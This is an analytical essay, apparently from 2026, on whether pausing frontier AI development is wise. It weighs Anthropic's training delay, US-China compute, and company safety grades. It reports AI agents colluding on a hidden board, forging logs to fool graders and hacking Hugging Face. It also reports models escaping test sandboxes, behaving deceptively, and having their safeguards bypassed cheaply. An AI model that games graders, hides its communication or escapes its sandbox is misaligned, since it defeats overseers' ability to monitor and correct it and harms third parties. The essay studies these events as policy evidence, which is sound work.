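Anthropic is the best recent example of a frontier developer holding back on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause but wants the industry to slow down enough to "navigate it safely". He also announced there that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training that uses a great deal of compute, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage as StanislavKrym quotes it, he gives two main reasons for the delay, improving the security around the model's weights and improving its alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

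Lifland, who wrote the AI Futures Project's response, reports that in its forecasters' model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they suspect this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run while its research continued. Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's estimate can both be right, because a company that releases a model late may lose customers and its place in the race while hardly changing when anyone builds something dangerous.

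Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between finishing each new frontier model and using it to research better ones. This would do more than the single delay if the company kept it up, because it slows every round in which AI helps build its successor. Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain. They are short because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

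Rivals did not stop. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) mentions no new delay at OpenAI. The company had held up training of its most powerful models in September, but it did so after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet, not in response to a competitor's example.

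A few days is too little time to judge whether Anthropic's example will persuade anyone, and even if nobody responded, that would be weak evidence about a national pause. Anthropic's researchers kept their jobs and most of their work, so they had little reason to leave. Any who wanted to train larger models could join a competitor in the same country. No chips sat idle, and there was no law to evade. A national pause would change all of these conditions at once, and would last long enough for a rival six months behind to exploit it.

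The delay also doesn't test the kind of one-company pause that Irving defends. Irving's company would stop all its frontier training, move its staff to alignment and products, and start training again if others did not follow. Anthropic set a restart date that did not depend on what others did. Irving concedes that companies would find a conditional promise hard to act on, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were really stopping. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies pointed to the same difficulty when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

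### Whether the United States could slow down alone

Parrack argues that the United States can be the first to slow down because its real advantage is in chips and will last for years. Labs would cap the compute they use for research but keep deploying AI, so this would be a slowdown rather than a pause. On the figures above, an American lab could give up about 70 per cent of its research compute and still match the pace of a Chinese lab with equally good models. It could use the freed compute for safety, security or serving customers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left to run AI in the economy and the armed forces.

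Parrack adds that rushing development saves less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. Slowing down would also give labs time to protect their models from spies.

The argument is much weaker for a full pause, because extra compute doesn't help a lab that isn't allowed to do research. The extra compute would help the United States catch up afterwards. If a Chinese lab had pulled two months ahead, an American lab that resumed research at 1.9 times the Chinese speed would catch up in about four months. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both sides have equally capable models. As AI does more of the research, the lab with the better model works faster, so a Chinese lab that took the lead might keep it even with fewer chips.

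*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the full version of the argument and considers three other ways it could fail: China might pool its compute when the United States cannot, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. If four American companies shared their country's compute equally and China put all of its own into one project, each company's advantage would fall from 3.5 times the compute of a single Chinese lab to little more than twice that of the project. The companies could still slow down, but by less.

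The time the United States needs to reduce the risk from AI matters as much as the size of its lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland still wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American labs resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

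That plan needs a shorter lead than a pause that lasts until researchers have solved alignment. With a lead of six months and a follower working at three quarters of the normal pace, four months of negotiation would use up half the lead. If the lead were really three months, the same talks would use up all of it.

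## Whether the developers who gained ground would be more dangerous

Losing a lead does the most harm if the developer who takes it would handle advanced AI worse. Belrose assumed this about companies abroad, governments that stay out of a pause, and illegal labs. A company may be careless, a government may use a perfectly obedient AI against other people, and an illegal lab may do either with nobody watching. There is plenty of evidence about companies, less about governments, and almost none about illegal labs.

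### American and Chinese companies

The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. It covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a company survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded each company in six domains against an absolute standard. Each company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

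| Company | Country | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | D | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C- | F | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
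| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large, and two of the Chinese companies score above xAI. Belrose's objection therefore depends on which company would reach dangerous AI first with a pause and which would without one. A pause that moved the lead from Anthropic to Z.ai would favor a company with a much worse record, but if xAI would otherwise have won, the change might be a slight improvement.

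Part of the gap comes from differences in how much companies publish. The Future of Life Institute warns that outsiders can hardly tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered its survey. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, a domain assessed on test results and real incidents rather than promises.

The difference is clearest in safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. All five American companies have one, and none of the Chinese companies does. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' marks largely to Chinese regulation, and one called leaving extreme risks to the government "complete passivity".

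Yet the American frameworks are not very binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own near a danger threshold, in some cases making their conduct depend on what competitors do. This supports an argument Belrose did not make, that if a careless follower catches up, the leader may become less careful too.

The index does not grade Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. But in July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. These scores don't measure Moonshot's caution,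 though a weaker model can do less damage.

Other tests are more directly relevant to safety. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that a security firm found Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test environment, and mentions similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) found that the newer model refuses almost all direct requests for help with an attack, but that its safeguards are easy to defeat. Their research group, FAR.AI, had tested four American models in July. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026), so weak safeguards are not unique to Chinese models.

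Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, which means Moonshot publishes its weights. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, points out that such models show the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. A company cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Open-weight models also did worst as autonomous agents in a new safety tracker described by Whitehead (2026) in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If a company that publishes its weights took the lead, safety would depend on the caution of everyone who ran its model, as well as the company's own. Belrose would find it hard to press this point, because she has herself leaned towards publishing weights.

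### Governments and illegal labs

When Belrose wrote, China already had binding national rules on generative AI and the United States had none. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-made content.

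These rules do constrain developers, but a lab could comply fully and still lose control of a model in its own data centre. The assessments deal mostly with chatbot output, such as forbidden political content or discrimination, and the 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

American policy has come closer to addressing the dangers that worry supporters of a pause. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also reports that one of three bills before Congress would require approval before any advanced model is released, which would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. So the American government is now probably stricter than China's on extreme risks, though only recently.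 China may be better able to stop its companies if it chose to, given how fast it moved against bitcoin miners.

Misuse is a separate matter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, argues that China spreads open-weight models deliberately to make other countries dependent on it. It also warns that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss. An annex discusses Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu) and the Chinese army's cyber force. The committee is not a neutral judge of a rival power, and Z.ai and Alibaba deny American allegations of military ties. Four American developers dropped their own bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

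Safety grades cannot show which government would do more harm with powerful AI. Anyone who fears authoritarian rule, as Amodei does, would object to China taking the lead even if its labs were the most careful in the world. Someone worried only about accidents should care how careful the labs are, regardless of their country.

Nobody has documented an illegal lab training a frontier model, so there is no comparable record for such labs. Belrose's claim that their need to hide would lead them to neglect safety is still plausible, and the recent history of the legal labs suggests why that need would be dangerous.

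### The leaders' own record

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Huxiu's *Agent"越狱"的120小时，与一份"粗制滥造"的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology press, gives a detailed account. From May, more than 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages on a secret board. Hundreds of them worked on forging logs to hide their cheating from OpenAI's automatic graders. About 700 joined the attack and took complete control of at least one server. OpenAI noticed more than a week after the attack began.

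*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had hacked companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Fortune reported in October that by the middle of that month OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June.

The cases are evidence of poor control, but OpenAI was open enough to publish them, and it would be wrong to rank it below a company that reports nothing. An illegal lab could have the same accident and would have strong reasons to conceal it. OpenAI let outside investigators in for six days, within narrow limits, whereas a lab in hiding could not warn its victims without exposing itself.

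OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because, according to its safety chief Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a release in a close race because of test results, though it lost little, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

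However, holding back a release does little to limit what a model can do before release. The model that attacked Hugging Face had never been on sale. The Future of Life Institute found that outside testing of OpenAI's models finished only after broad internal use. Belrose's fifth step therefore holds for the leading companies only as a matter of degree. They are more careful than their Chinese competitors, but no company scored above D+ for its preparations against extreme risks.

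### More labs to coordinate

In the email that Astral Codex Ten printed, Stein-Perlman, who proposed the rising compute ceiling, worried mainly that China catching up would make it harder for the leading labs to be on friendly terms and avoid racing near the end. He thought this would be easier with fewer leading labs, and easier still if all of them were in one country. He was less concerned that China has worse values or that its labs are less safe.

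If each leading lab had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a late pause, and one refusal were enough to prevent it, the chance of a pause would be 73 per cent with three labs and 59 per cent with five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how adding labs can make agreement less likely even if every newcomer is as careful as the leaders. Stein-Perlman's point would therefore hold even if Belrose's fifth step were entirely wrong.

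This argument against a pause is weaker than it looks, because American labs have raced each other and loosened their pledges with their competitors in mind, even though they share a country. If governments make the agreement, the number of governments is what matters, so a second Chinese lab adds little difficulty when China has to sign anyway.

### When a change of leader outweighs the time gained

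Invented numbers can illustrate how much has to go wrong before a pause does net harm. Without a pause, a careful leader has a 90 per cent chance of reaching dangerous AI first and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A less careful developer has the remaining 10 per cent chance of getting there first and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of causing one. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%.

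If a pause lowers the careful leader's risk to *c* per cent but raises the less careful developer's chance of arriving first to *q*, the total risk in per cent becomes (1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × 30. This exceeds 21 when *q* is greater than (21 − *c*) / (30 − *c*).

| Careful leader's risk after the pause | The pause does net harm if the other's chance of arriving first exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20% (no improvement) | 10% |
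| 18% | 25% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 10% | 55% |

If the pause halves the leader's risk, it does harm only if the less careful developer becomes the favourite to win. If the pause does not lower the leader's risk, any rise in the other developer's chance of winning above its original 10 per cent does harm. If both developers are equally risky at 20 per cent, no shift in their chances of winning makes the pause harmful, because it makes no difference who wins.

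The followers' risk may also change. If they adopt safety methods that the leader discovers during the pause, and their risk falls from 30 to 25 per cent, the threshold in the last row rises from 55 to 73 per cent. The length of the pause affects *q*, and a pause that ends well before the followers catch up need not change the odds much.

Dividing every risk in the example by twenty does not change the thresholds, so a general belief that AI is fairly safe does not help Belrose's objection. The objection depends heavily on the more specific belief that alignment would go about as well without a pause. If that is true, a pause removes little risk, and even a small shift in the lead would add more risk than the pause removes.

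Belrose based some of that optimism on how well developers had trained language models to behave, for instance to refuse racist requests. Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and others replied, according to Astral Codex Ten, that such training might produce an AI that is pleasant to the people with power over it while pursuing other goals. After the debate, Manheim thought that most of the disagreement over a pause was about predictions like these, and that evidence would gradually narrow it.

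The evidence since then mostly favours the critics. Developers everywhere can now train models to refuse most harmful requests, as Kimi's refusals show. But agents that forged logs to deceive their graders did something close to what Harth and Byrnes feared. The agents seem to have been pursuing good scores rather than power, which is less alarming than a hidden long-term plan, but it still led to a real attack on another company. That attack makes it hard to argue that ordinary training gives good enough alignment at almost no cost.

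That makes extra time look more valuable, but only if what researchers learn from today's models during a pause carries over to stronger ones. If it does not, the leader's risk barely falls and the top row of the table applies, however badly alignment has gone so far.

### The worry restated in 2026

In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, including work going underground or shifting "towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". He is least worried about a front-runner that uses its own lead to take precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks an international ban without tight enforcement would be more dangerous, because development would continue only among the states least willing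 to cooperate and those that cheat.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely this is. His models compare launch dates as if somebody could choose one, and include no second developer who might win, so they give the worry no numerical support. The paper does not oppose every pause, since it favours moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. Bostrom says in an introductory note that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, which most supporters of a pause adopt. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His complaint is fair about the paper's main emphasis, but it does not answer the point about less scrupulous developers.

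*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post of August 2026, describes a stronger motive for running an illegal lab than Belrose did. It records a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs. Antra argues that AI gives its owner power even in secret, whereas a weapon of mass destruction is of little use to an owner who keeps it secret. At present few people try to build better AI with little compute, because they expect the big labs to get there first. A pause would remove that competition and draw money and talent into hidden work on efficiency. Antra doubts that anyone could regulate training for more than three or four years before somebody defected.

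The supporter became less keen on a quick pause, but several commenters were unconvinced. One replied that nobody can hide a data centre that draws several gigawatts. Antra answered that research on new designs needs only billions of dollars and many megawatts, which people could conceal. At the 2025 price, a billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100s. Running for a hundred days at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times as many as GPT-4 took. A lab with that much compute would be serious, but it would need much better algorithms to overtake companies that already had far more compute before they paused. It would also have to obtain the chips without the sellers or the authorities noticing. Another commenter guessed that the compute governments could track would be about a hundred times the amount they could never trace.

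The commenter who raised the data centres also asked why efficiency would pay better once large-scale training was ruled out, since companies already pursue it wherever it is profitable. That is a good answer for companies operating legally, but a weaker one for the outsider antra has in mind, who stays away today only because the leaders would win.

Antra also argued that safety methods found during a pause must be convincing enough, and require few enough resources, for people who ignored the pause to use them. This is a stricter version of the point in Belrose's footnote about shared research. Followers who copy the leaders' models have good reason to copy safety methods that also make an AI more reliable for its users, but much less reason to copy a method that only slows them down.
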